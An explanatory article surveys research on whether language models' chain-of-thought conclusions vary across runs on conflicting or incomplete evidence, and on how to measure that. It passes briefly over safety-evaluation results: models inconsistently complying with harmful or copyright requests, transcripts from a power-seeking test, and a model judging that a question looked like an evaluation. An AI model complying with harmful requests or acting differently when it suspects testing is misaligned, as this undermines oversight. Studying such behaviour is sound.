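# Contradictory inputs and chain-of-thought: are free-form conclusions inconsistent, and do structured prompts fix it?

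## Chain-of-thought, defective inputs and the claim to be tested

Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a large language model writes out before it gives its answer. Researchers introduced it in 2022 to help models solve problems that take several steps, and developers have since trained models to do it without being asked. People also use it to work out what happened from witness statements, logs or search results that disagree or have gaps. The model may then reach different conclusions on different runs of the same prompt. Guides to prompt writing often recommend a reasoning template, a prompt that prescribes the reasoning steps, because it is supposed to make the conclusions consistent.

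In an invented case, an investigator wants to know whether a delivery reached a warehouse before an alarm went off there at 21:10. The gate log shows the truck entering at 21:02, but the guard says it came after the alarm. According to a note from last month, the gate clock ran twelve minutes slow. The driver's phone record, which might have settled the question, is missing.

If the gate clock is still twelve minutes slow, the truck logged at 21:02 entered at 21:14, four minutes after the alarm, and the log is consistent with the guard's account. If somebody has reset the clock since the note, the truck entered at 21:02 and the guard is wrong. The file doesn't show whether anybody did.

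### How a model writes, and why early sentences matter

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words, "all" has a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so everything the model has already written is part of the input for the next token.

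A setting called temperature, τ, controls how adventurous the draw is. The program divides each score u by τ before applying softmax:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ(j) exp(u(j)/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities are those above. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to .59, and at 0.1 to .95. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As τ approaches zero the program always takes the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding, and the same prompt should then always yield the same text. (In practice even temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs, as *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) notes.)

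Lowering the temperature may not give the conclusion that most runs would reach, where a run is one complete answer to a prompt. Greedy decoding picks the likeliest token at each step, but a series of likely tokens can lead to an unlikely conclusion. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give an example from GPT-3.5, an older model, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They took a greedily decoded answer, replaced each token in turn with its probable alternatives, and had the model complete the text many times. On one factual question, the most common answer among these continuations was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. There the distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara, a wrong answer that greedy decoding would repeat on every run.

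Some of the tokens at which an answer forks are obvious. If the model has written that the current year is 2021, it will name Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state, and if it has written 2024, it will name King Charles. Other forking tokens were punctuation marks. In the delivery case, a run that opens with the log entry is more likely to conclude "before the alarm", while one that opens with the slow clock is more likely to conclude "after".

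In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recover from a faulty first step in competition mathematics. They gave two small models either a correct piece of reasoning as the first step or the same text with the answer shifted by 1 or 10, and let them continue. With the faulty version, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% in one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% in the other. Some of this drop may have come from the models copying the wrong answer. Liao and colleagues had deleted the sentences that announced the answer, but the altered number remained in the working. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that models reading a finished chain follow explicit answer text more than the computation around it.

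In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) left the reasoning intact but cut it short after each sentence and forced an answer. The model's confidence usually jumped to its final level at a single sentence, on average near the middle of the text. Gemma-4-26B typically reached that point after 13–23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Later sentences in which the model appeared to recheck its work barely changed the answer. Before the jump, though, the models sometimes settled on a different answer with some confidence and then dropped it. An early sentence influences the outcome without fixing it, which is a problem for a strict version of what *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) calls hypothesis lock-in, an idealised model in which the first hypothesis constrains all the reasoning after it.

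These experiments on reasoning models used mathematics problems, logic puzzles and science questions, each with one verifiable answer. Early sentences plausibly matter at least as much when the evidence is evenly balanced, since the model then has less reason to change direction, but the experiments do not test that.

### Free-form reasoning, templates and output formats

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from January 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples into a prompt and achieved the best accuracy at the time on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. A few months later Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the instruction "Let's think step by step". This leaves the steps and their order to the model, producing free-form chain-of-thought.

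A reasoning model needs no such instruction because its developers have trained it to produce a long chain-of-thought. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, for instance, write their reasoning in a marked block and then state a conclusion. This reasoning is also free-form unless the prompt prescribes its steps. Even then, the template may constrain only the visible answer and not the reasoning block.

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, provide a good specimen of a template. Their task is to decide, without running any code, whether two patches to a program would produce the same test results. The template requires the model to state what each patch changes, trace every test under both patches, give a counterexample if the results differ, and only then conclude. A template for the delivery case might ask for a list of the evidence, then the conflicts, then what would have to be true of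 the gate clock for each side to be right, then a verdict. (Other templates divide the work differently, for example by competing hypotheses.)

An output format, by contrast, fixes the shape of the answer, such as a JSON object (a standard machine-readable layout) with one field for "before" or "after", and need not prescribe any reasoning. In *Chain of Evidences and Evidence to Generate*, Parvez (2024) uses one instruction to request step-by-step reasoning with explicit evidence from the supplied text and a separate, optional one to request JSON. Ugare and Chandra make the same distinction when they attribute their gains to structuring "the reasoning process, not just the output format".

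Because a model writes from left to right, a JSON object with fields for evidence and conflicts ahead of the verdict works much like a template. If the verdict field comes first, the model writes its verdict before any evidence, at least in the visible answer. Parvez's JSON instruction names the answer field before the evidence field.

### Contradictory premises, conflicting evidence and missing facts

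Inputs can be defective in several ways, and each calls for a different response.

Contradictory premises are statements given as true that cannot all be true. Suppose the investigator tells the model, as established facts, that the truck arrived before the alarm and that it did not. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from these premises. The first premise implies "the truck arrived before the alarm or the guard was asleep", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. The second premise rules out the first part, so the guard was asleep. The same two steps prove that the guard was awake. Logicians call this explosion, and it means that a valid derivation from contradictory premises is no reason to believe the conclusion. A good answer points out the contradiction and asks which premise to give up.

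Conflicting evidence consists of reports or arguments that point to different conclusions. It can be true both that the log has 21:02 and that the guard says "after the alarm", so logic does not break down here. A good answer weighs the two by considering how the clock or the guard might be wrong. Models do not necessarily weigh them sensibly. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), which used synthetic conflicts between sources, found that models followed recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability. In the delivery case, that habit would favour the fresh log entry over the old note that casts doubt on it.

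Experimenters also disagree about what the model should do with a conflict. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes deliberately misleading evidence, which the model is supposed to exclude to find the correct answer. The fact-checking prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) instead offers "conflicting" as a verdict, separate from "not enough information", and forbids the model from treating a conflict as a refutation. An answer that reports an unresolved conflict would therefore fail in the first setup and succeed in the second.

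Fragmentary input lacks a fact needed to settle the question. A model should then abstain, meaning decline to choose a conclusion, or ask for the missing fact. In case studies from *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 instead tried to fill the gap itself when a problem lacked a premise. The same error in the delivery case would be to assume, without saying so, that the clock is still slow.

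The delivery file has conflicting evidence and a missing fact. A careful reader might lean towards "after", because one plausible assumption about the clock reconciles the log with the guard's account, but would state that assumption and ask for the phone record or the clock's repair history. It is also defensible to answer "I cannot tell from this", but not to answer "before" or "after" without qualification, even if the model gives the same answer repeatedly.

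### The claim and its four premises

The claim is easy to find in teaching material. Brain Drip's course page *Structured Reasoning Formats* recommends templates for consistency, on the grounds that free-form reasoning leads to "highly variable output formats", with some answers opening with the verdict and others with the context. This reason concerns layout. Two runs on the delivery case could be laid out differently and both conclude "after", or share every heading and reach opposite verdicts. A consistent layout helps programmers parse the answers, but it isn't evidence that the conclusions agree.

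The scholarly literature comes closer to the claim, but its wording needs careful reading. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists "incorrect reasoning and instability" among the problems of chain-of-thought prompting. Parvez complains of "inconsistent output generation", but the paper later describes outputs that are inconsistent with the supplied text, which is a matter of accuracy. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest why free-form reasoning might be unreliable. When the links between evidence and claim are buried in prose, people and models have to reconstruct the argument repeatedly and may introduce errors of judgment in doing so. Their remedy is an editable map of the argument, which is more than a prompt.

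*Evidence-Driven Decision Support for AI Model Selection in Research Software Engineering* (2025) makes the most direct claim about repeated runs. It contrasts structured systems with free-form responses and says that structured systems "can minimize divergence between multiple AI runs". However, these systems use strict decision rules, not prompt templates. To reduce variation in its own use of language models, the study instead asked each question three times and kept the majority answer.

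Ugare and Chandra best state the claim for templates proper. They write that, unlike unstructured chain-of-thought, their template acts as a certificate: "the agent cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims". On 170 difficult pairs of patches, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% but took about 2.8 times as many steps. "Cannot" is too strong, since their error analysis includes runs in which the model assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions. They measured accuracy, not agreement between runs. If a template stops a model from skipping evidence, its runs should agree more often, but that is an inference from their result.

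Put together, these sources yield a claim with four premises:

1. Conclusions vary. Repeated runs on the same defective input reach different conclusions, and not just differently worded ones.
2. Free-form reasoning is the cause. The runs diverge because the model chooses its own steps, and would not diverge as much anyway because the evidence is balanced or the sampling is random.
3. Templates reduce the variation. With the model, the input and the settings held fixed, prescribing the steps makes the conclusions agree more often.
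4. The steadier conclusion is worth having. It is more often right, or more candid about what the input leaves open.

The second premise is the one people most often take for granted. Write x for the prompt, r for a chain of reasoning and c for a conclusion. Then

P(c | x) = Σ(r) P(r | x) · P(c | x, r)

Conclusions can vary because the model writes different chains, or because the same chain allows different conclusions. A template changes x, and therefore both factors. It could make conclusions more consistent by starting every run from the same place, even if free-form reasoning had not caused the variation. In the delivery case, a template that began with "list the logged times" might produce "before" on every run. The third premise would then be true, but the fourth would be very doubtful.

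*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) provides slight evidence of that trade-off. It tested several prompts on a single puzzle about a car wash 100 meters away. The model gave a correct first answer in 85% of runs with a reasoning template, and in none with two prompts that lacked one. But when a follow-up message challenged the wrong answers, the model corrected 95–100% of the unstructured ones and only 67% of the templated ones. The 67% is weak evidence because it comes from the small fraction of templated runs that failed at first. The paper's explanation is that earlier text constrains later text in all these models, so a wrong answer with a full structured argument behind it gives the model more to contradict.

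## What counts as an inconsistent conclusion, and how to measure it

To test whether conclusions vary, researchers first have to decide which disagreements count. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradict each other. Four kinds of inconsistency matter for the claim about templates, and a prompt that fixes one may not fix the others.

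### Four kinds of inconsistency

Suppose the investigator submits the delivery file 20 times and gets "after" on 14 runs and "before" on 6. This is inconsistency between runs on identical input, which is what the first premise is about. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the psychologists' term "test-retest reliability" for consistency between runs.

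A model can give the same answer on every run and still change its conclusion when somebody rewords or reorders the input. At temperature zero, it might always answer "after" if the guard's statement comes first in the file and "before" if the gate log does. An investigator who used only one version would not notice. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used deterministic decoding to rule out differences from random sampling, and up to 47% of its sets of paraphrased questions still contained conflicting answers.

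The chain-of-thought can also contradict the answer that follows it. A model might add twelve minutes to 21:02, write that 21:14 is later than the alarm, and then return "before". If it did this on every run and with every wording, all its conclusions would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the contradiction.

Finally, a model can give incompatible answers to logically related questions. It might always say yes when asked whether the truck entered before the alarm, and always say yes when asked whether the alarm came before the truck. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) tests for a less obvious conflict by replacing one step of a question with the model's own answer to that step and checking whether the final answer stays the same. In the delivery case, the investigator would ask how slow the gate clock was that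 night, add the model's reply to the file as a fact, and ask the main question again. Several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 did poorly on such tests.

A double negative is both a rewording and a related question, so the two categories can overlap. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of questions generated from templates. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of the propositional logic families but only 50% of those with nested negation.

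Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, measured three of the four kinds on the same models. They gave each model a question with several candidate answers and asked which were correct, then separately which were incorrect. On one problem, GPT-4 picked C as the correct answer and then listed C, D and E as incorrect. Their score compares the answers the model listed as correct with those it did not list as incorrect, and runs from 0 (identical sets) to 100 (no overlap). Here the first set is C and the second is A and B, so the score is 100. Averaged over three datasets, GPT-4 scored 40 and the much smaller Llama 3 scored 80.

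GPT-4 was the most coherent of the six models on that test, but it varied more between runs and between paraphrases than most of the others. Ahn and Yin found that much of this difference arose because some of the weaker models often returned nothing usable, and a model that fails in the same way five times looks perfectly consistent. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model can be consistent in one way and inconsistent in another. Experimenters should count empty and unreadable answers separately.

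### Counting disagreements between runs

Textual similarity is a poor measure of whether two answers reach the same conclusion. In *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025) asked models the same cybersecurity questions repeatedly and scored each pair of responses on four measures of textual similarity. One was the Jaccard index, which can be computed by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. "The truck entered the warehouse before the alarm went off" and "The truck entered the warehouse after the alarm went off" contradict each other, but they share seven of nine distinct words. Their index is 78%, above the 70% that the study's most lenient setting required. For this reason, *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a separate count of changed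 decisions.

So the experimenter first reduces each run to a conclusion, such as "before", "after" or "cannot tell", and then counts. Let n be the number of runs on one question and n(j) the number that reach conclusion j. Stability is the share of runs that give the most common conclusion:

S = max(j) n(j) / n

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, use this formula, and a split of 14 to 6 gives 14/20, or 70%. The flip rate is the chance that two different runs, drawn at random, disagree:

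F = 1 − Σ(j) n(j)·(n(j) − 1) / (n·(n − 1))

With 20 runs, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to draw a first run and then a second. In 14 × 6 = 84 of them, "after" comes first and "before" second, and in another 84 the order is reversed. The flip rate is 168/380, or about 44%.

When there are more than two possible conclusions, two sets of runs can have the same stability but different flip rates. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), one model refused a request for a copyrighted passage in 10 of 20 runs, partly complied in 7 and fully complied in 3. Stability is 50%, as it would be with an even split between two conclusions. But the flip rate is 64%, against 53% for the even split, because the minority runs also disagree among themselves. Stability also tends to be higher in small samples. A model that chose between two conclusions by tossing a fair coin would have an average stability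 of about 69% over five runs and 59% over twenty, because short series of tosses are often lopsided. Its flip rate would average 50% in both cases, so the flip rate is better for comparing experiments of different sizes.

Many studies instead report the share of questions with any disagreement. For Q questions,

U = (number of questions with S < 1) / Q

This share grows with the number of runs. If a model gives a rare answer with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)^n. An answer that appears 2% of the time has a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 5 runs and a 33% chance in 20. An experimenter could triple the number of "unstable" questions by running the same model 20 times instead of 5, while the expected flip rate stayed at about 4%.

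Larsen's own results show how much depends on such choices. He tested four small models on 876 harmful requests, with five runs at each of four temperatures, and had another language model label every response. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with any disagreement was 5.1% in the five runs at temperature 0 and 23.6% in the five at temperature 1. Over all twenty runs it was 27.3%, a figure that mixes the effect of more runs with that of different temperatures. When a different model did the labelling, it rose to 32%. (Larsen calls this share the "flip rate", so his percentages are not comparable with F above.)

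### Correcting for chance

Statisticians often want to know how much agreement exceeds what would arise by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which they devised for panels of human raters, can treat each run as a rater. For each question i, let A(i) = 1 − F(i) be the chance that two runs agree, and let Ā be its average over all questions. Let p(j) be the share of all runs, on all questions together, that reach conclusion j. Then

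κ = (Ā − E) / (1 − E), where E = Σ(j) p(j)²

E is the agreement expected if every run picked its conclusion at random in these overall proportions. Kappa is 1 when the runs always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

In an invented example, ten files each have a 14–6 split. If the majority conclusion is "after" in five files and "before" in the other five, Ā is 0.56, E is 0.50 and kappa is 0.12. If it is "after" in all ten, E rises to 0.58 and kappa drops to −0.05, although the files are no less stable.

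Real data also show this sensitivity to lopsided answers. In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), one variable had 92% agreement but a kappa of only 0.36. That study appears to compare the model's labels with human ones rather than one run with another, but the arithmetic is the same. This sensitivity matters for templates because a good template might lead the model to answer "cannot tell" on nearly every contradictory file. If it did so in 19 of 20 runs on each file, the flip rate would be only 10%, but kappa would again be −0.05.

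An advantage of kappa is that it doesn't automatically change with the number of runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had language models grade texts repeatedly and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa. It found no significant difference between three runs and five. When agreement is very high, correcting for chance may be unnecessary. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran language models as judges five times at temperature 0 and found at least 95.5% agreement for every combination of model and prompt. It dropped kappa on the grounds that it added nothing.

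### Mismatches between reasoning and answer

None of these formulas involves the chain-of-thought. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) proposes a way to check whether an answer follows from the reasoning printed above it. This kind of consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness, which requires the printed reasoning to reflect how the model reached the answer. Testing faithfulness takes experiments, such as adding a hint to the prompt and seeing what changes. A reader can check consistency from the transcript alone, but a consistent transcript may still contain reasoning that the model made up to fit its answer.

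Santano's scanner is a prompt that has Claude Opus 4.6 go through a series of checks and stop at the first that applies:

1. The reasoning does not engage with the question (absent reasoning).
2. It argues in incompatible directions (contradictory reasoning).
3. It is incoherent without openly contradicting itself (apparent confusion).
4. It concludes one thing and the answer says another (reasoning reversal).
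5. It raises specific considerations that the answer ignores (reasoning abandonment).
6. It is too thin to have produced so specific an answer (perfunctory reasoning).

In the delivery case, working out 21:14 and then answering "before" would be a reversal. Noting that the phone record is missing and then answering "after" without qualification would be abandonment. Weighing several options before settling on one does not count as a fault.

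To validate the scanner, Santano took 60 transcripts from a test of power-seeking behaviour and altered many of them by hand to introduce a known fault. When the scanner flagged a transcript, it was right 96% of the time (precision), but it found only 71% of the faults (recall). It correctly identified none of the five cases of contradictory reasoning. This gap matters here because a model working from contradictory material seems especially likely to reason that way.

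Santano then applied the scanner to three other models on existing safety evaluations. The rate of inconsistency ranged from 0 to 26% across models and tests. It was mostly low on open-ended moral questions (about 1% for two models and 10% for the third) and higher on multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation. The 26% came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about which stage of its development a piece of text came from. In one flagged case, the model first favoured pretraining in its reasoning, then concluded that the question looked like part of an evaluation, but still answered pretraining.

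These rates overstate how often models argue for one answer and give another. In most of the flagged cases, the reasoning was absent or perfunctory, and at least one transcript contained no reasoning at all. Google supplies only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so a step that looks missing may have been left out of the summary. Santano had to drop GPT-5.4 because the test setup returned no reasoning from it. Anyone comparing templates would have the same problem with any model whose developer hides the chain-of-thought.

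### Disagreement beneath identical answers

Runs can reach the same answer for incompatible reasons. If all 20 runs on the delivery file output "after", the flip rate is zero, even if half of the answers rest on the guard being trustworthy and the other half on the guard being unreliable but the clock being slow.

Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, look for hidden disagreement by having a model rank its own solutions. They sample five solutions to a question and show the model pairs of them, asking each time which is better. One trial consists of four comparisons, chosen at random but always linking all five solutions. From these they estimate a strength θ for each solution with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise contests into ratings:

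P(i beats j) = exp(θ(i)) / (exp(θ(i)) + exp(θ(j)))

PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original ranking of web pages, then converts the estimated win probabilities into five weights that add up to 1. After five such trials, the researchers measure how far the weights differ from trial to trial:

instability = H(average weights) − average of H(weights in each trial)

Here H is entropy, −Σ w·log(w), which is zero if one solution has all the weight and largest if all five have equal weight. Suppose one trial gives all the weight to solution A and another gives it all to B. Each trial has zero entropy, but the average weights are half and half, with an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, so the instability is 0.69. If both trials had given all the weight to A, the instability would be zero.

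In the paper's illustration, five solutions all reach the same wrong answer, 20, but one of them ranks first in one trial and last in another. Chaudhury and colleagues tested whether such changes in ranking help identify questions that a model does not reliably get right, using five models and eight benchmarks. They combined this signal with disagreement between answers and scored the result by how well it separated reliable questions from the rest. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the score for Amazon Nova Premier rose from 0.584 to 0.718. On HotpotQA, which mainly tests fact retrieval, the combination did worse than disagreement alone for the strongest models, and the score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.839 to 0.742. The five solutions there were too alike for the model to rank them meaningfully.

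The researchers also replaced the model's judgments with random ones. If the instability measure's signal came from the judgments, its ability to identify unreliable questions should have dropped to chance, which is 0.5 on the scale they used. It dropped to roughly that level for three of the five models. For DeepSeek R1 it fell only from 0.84 to 0.75, so much of the measure's apparent success did not come from the judgments. Each trial also compares different pairs, so even a model with perfectly fixed preferences would get somewhat different weights from trial to trial. Instability is therefore an imperfect measure of wavering.

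Structural uncertainty is best reported next to the flip rate and kept out of it, because the conclusion itself has not changed. It is still useful for judging a template. A template that brought the flip rate to zero while the rankings remained unstable might have standardised the verdict without settling the conflict in the evidence. (Whether a unanimous verdict is right is a separate matter again.)

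### What "restores consistency" requires

Templates restore consistency only if contradictory input reduced it and the template brought it back. Comparing two prompts on contradictory files cannot establish this, because the template might make the model more consistent on any input. The test needs repeated runs in four conditions: free-form reasoning and the template, each with clean and with contradictory input. For the delivery case, the clean file could have the guard's account match the gate log and replace the note that the clock runs slow with one that it keeps good time. This would keep the file's length and order nearly the same.

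Write F for the flip rate averaged over many files. The restoration is the extra flip rate that contradiction causes under free-form reasoning, minus the extra that it causes under the template:

R = [F(free, contradictory) − F(free, clean)] − [F(template, contradictory) − F(template, clean)]

With invented numbers:

| Prompt | Clean input | Contradictory input | Extra due to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
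| Free-form | 6% | 40% | 34 points |
| Template | 4% | 18% | 14 points |

The restoration is 34 − 14 = 20 points, so the template removed a little over half of the inconsistency that contradiction introduced. Full restoration would have removed all 34 points.

Suppose the flip rates were 20% and 40% under free-form reasoning and 5% and 25% under the template. The template is clearly useful, because it lowers the flip rate by 15 points on both kinds of file. But R is zero, and someone who tested only the contradictory files would have wrongly concluded that the template resolves contradictions.

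R can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the free-form flip rates were 6% on clean files and 40% on contradictory ones, as in the table, and the template's were 26% and 40%. R would again be 20 points, even though the template raised the flip rate on clean files and left it unchanged on contradictory ones. So a claim of restoration needs both a positive R and a lower flip rate on contradictory input, and an experimenter should publish all four rates.

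The prompts must also offer the same possible conclusions. If only the template mentions "cannot tell", any difference in results may come from that option rather than the prescribed steps. Contradictory premises, conflicting evidence and missing facts need separate tests, because a good answer looks different in each case. Each run must also generate a new reply. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns that some software stores a reply and reuses it when the same prompt is repeated, which would produce a flip rate of zero for any prompt.

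Such a test takes a lot of runs. If the runs on one file split 14–6 for "after", the true share for "after" could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, and the true flip rate from about 25% to 50%. Averaging over many files narrows this range, but R combines the errors of four averages. If each has a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of R is 8 points, so when the measured restoration is 20 points, the true value could easily be 5 or 35. Using matched versions of the same files in all four cells helps by canceling some of the differences between files.

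## How much conclusions vary when the evidence is balanced

The first premise is that repeated runs on the same defective input reach different conclusions. This should be most likely when the evidence is closely balanced, because a sensible reader could then decide either way. In experiments on court cases and on choosing the better of two answers, conclusions did vary, but usually on a minority of inputs, and the amount of variation differed greatly between models.

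### Early experiments on ambiguous input

In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023), Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues gave OpenAI models short number sequences that fit more than one rule. They asked for the next number in one prompt and the rule in another, then checked whether the two answers matched. GPT-4's answers matched 82% of the time, compared with 67% for text-davinci-003, an older model. Valid answers picked at random would have matched about 15% of the time or less.

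The researchers measured consistency between related questions, not between runs, and used greedy decoding. They also found that text-davinci-003 almost always gave the other correct continuations a higher probability than any incorrect one. A model can therefore repeat one answer at temperature zero while giving considerable probability to another.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) did repeat identical prompts, in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. Five models advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait, writing 20 recommendations per simulation at temperature 1. The researchers scored how much each pair of recommendations differed in meaning. On their scale, replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08 on average and changing a text's meaning scored 0.37. All five models scored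 far higher than rewording alone would, and the OpenAI models still did at temperature 0.2.

The score does not show how often the decision changed. One pair of GPT-4 texts scored 0.73, yet both recommended diplomacy through the United Nations and stronger defences for a naval task force. One added that a damaged destroyer should withdraw for repairs. The other proposed $200 million for automated defence systems and permission for crews to use flares and sound cannons. Open-ended recommendations have many parts, so two can differ a good deal without being opposed. Reversals are easier to count when a question has only two possible answers.

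### Five hundred split court decisions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built a set of such questions from 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge on the panel had dissented. They left out very long decisions, cases based on state law, and very short decisions, which tend to be decided on procedure. OpenAI's o1 model then condensed each case to about 665 words on average, with three paragraphs giving the facts and two giving the best arguments for each side. They instructed o1 to present both sides with equal strength, not to hint at the court's ruling, and to change the names so that the tested models would not recognise the case.

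For each question, the researchers asked the model which party should prevail and told it to think step by step, so the reasoning was free-form. The replies were often long legal analyses, so the researchers sent a second message asking for a clear verdict. They put every question 20 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at temperature 0 and with the other available settings chosen to minimise randomness.

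Claude found for both parties at least once on 53 of the 500 questions (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini on 252 (50.4%). The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. Its fixed temperature of 1 should have made it less stable, but it was unstable on only 14 (28%, ±12 points).

A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 runs disagreed with the rest, so these percentages are much higher than the flip rates. If all of GPT-4o's unstable questions had split 19–1, its average flip rate over the 500 questions would be 4.3%. If they had all split 10–10, it would be 22.6%. The same calculation gives a range of 1.1% to 5.6% for Claude and 5.0% to 26.5% for Gemini. For GPT-4o and Gemini, disproportionately many splits were close to unanimous.

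A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had found for opposite parties, and judged none of the analyses unsound. The model had weighed the arguments or interests differently. One case concerned a restriction on commercial speech, which is lawful only if it goes no further than necessary. All three models upheld the restriction on some runs and rejected it on others, depending on whether they judged that it met this rather vague standard. This variation is what the first premise predicts, but it isn't evidence of careless reasoning.

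Although human judges had disagreed on every question, the models often gave consistent verdicts. Claude reached the same verdict 20 times in a row on almost 90% of the questions. Which questions were unstable depended largely on the model. Only 24 were unstable for all three models, though this was about twice the 11.5 expected if the models' instabilities were unrelated.

The questions may not have been as balanced as intended. The models' verdicts agreed with one another 70–79% of the time but with the court's only 46–54% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that o1's summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training leads the models to similar answers. If the summaries did favour one side, more balanced questions would probably have produced more instability.

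Questions that divide people do not necessarily divide models. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examined how Thai bar exam essays are marked, including on points the marking regulations don't cover. On 15 marks used for comparison, the agreement score was 0.36 among human examiners and 0.77 among three leading models, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study measured agreement between different models, not between runs of one model, but it suggests that disagreement among experts is an unreliable sign that a model's conclusions will vary.

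### Newer models on legal questions

The four models in the legal-question study date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a direct repetition of it on current models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reused some of the questions but varied the advocates' arguments to test how easily they swayed a model, so a changed verdict there would not show instability on identical input.

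The nearest substitute is an experiment in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They gave GPT-5 a fictional case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the court had to decide which state's law applied. The file contained a brief for each side and the full text of the legal sources they cited.

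The case had eight versions. In four, the court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other four, it had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the original experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. The human judges reached the legally expected answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs (25 on each version, at temperature 1), so its flip rate was zero on every version. Gemini 3 Pro was equally consistent.

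Six other models, most of them older, reached the expected answer in 50–92% of runs, but those percentages do not measure stability. GPT-4.1 reached the same conclusion in every run of a given version, yet it scored 50% because it always applied the law of the state where the parties lived, which was right in only half of the versions.

The original experimenters wrote the case so that the law would support one answer, which makes it easier than a split appeal. Posner and Saran doubt that the experimenters fully succeeded, because they think the "most significant relationship" standard lets a court decide either way. GPT-5 was just as consistent on the versions that used this standard, which is some evidence that newer models vary less even when the law leaves a choice. But this is only one case, while the 500 appeals covered many areas of law.

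A December 2025 *National Law Review* article, *Same Question, Different Answers* (unrelated to the paraphrasing study of the same name), reports far less consistency. It gives results for legal tasks run 1,000 times each on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Consistency was 97–100% on multiple-choice questions, 17–61% on complex legal analysis, and 62–92% on analysis tasks with fewer, shorter parts.

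Two answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched. If one run found a contract clause unenforceable because it was too broad and another because it was too vague, the two could count as inconsistent. The figures for legal analysis therefore probably overstate how often the conclusion itself changed.

### Models as judges of other models' answers

Most of the repeated-run data on models from 2025 and 2026 come from tests of language models as judges, which developers often use to decide, for example, which of two answers to a prompt is better. The judge has to weigh competing considerations, much as an investigator weighs conflicting evidence, but it compares the quality of two texts rather than working out what happened from records that disagree. These results therefore bear on the first premise only indirectly.

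In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare a candidate model's answers with a fixed baseline model's on 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The two sets of answers were about equally good overall. Yorke ran the comparison three times on the same day at temperature 0. Between any two runs, the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21.2% of the prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

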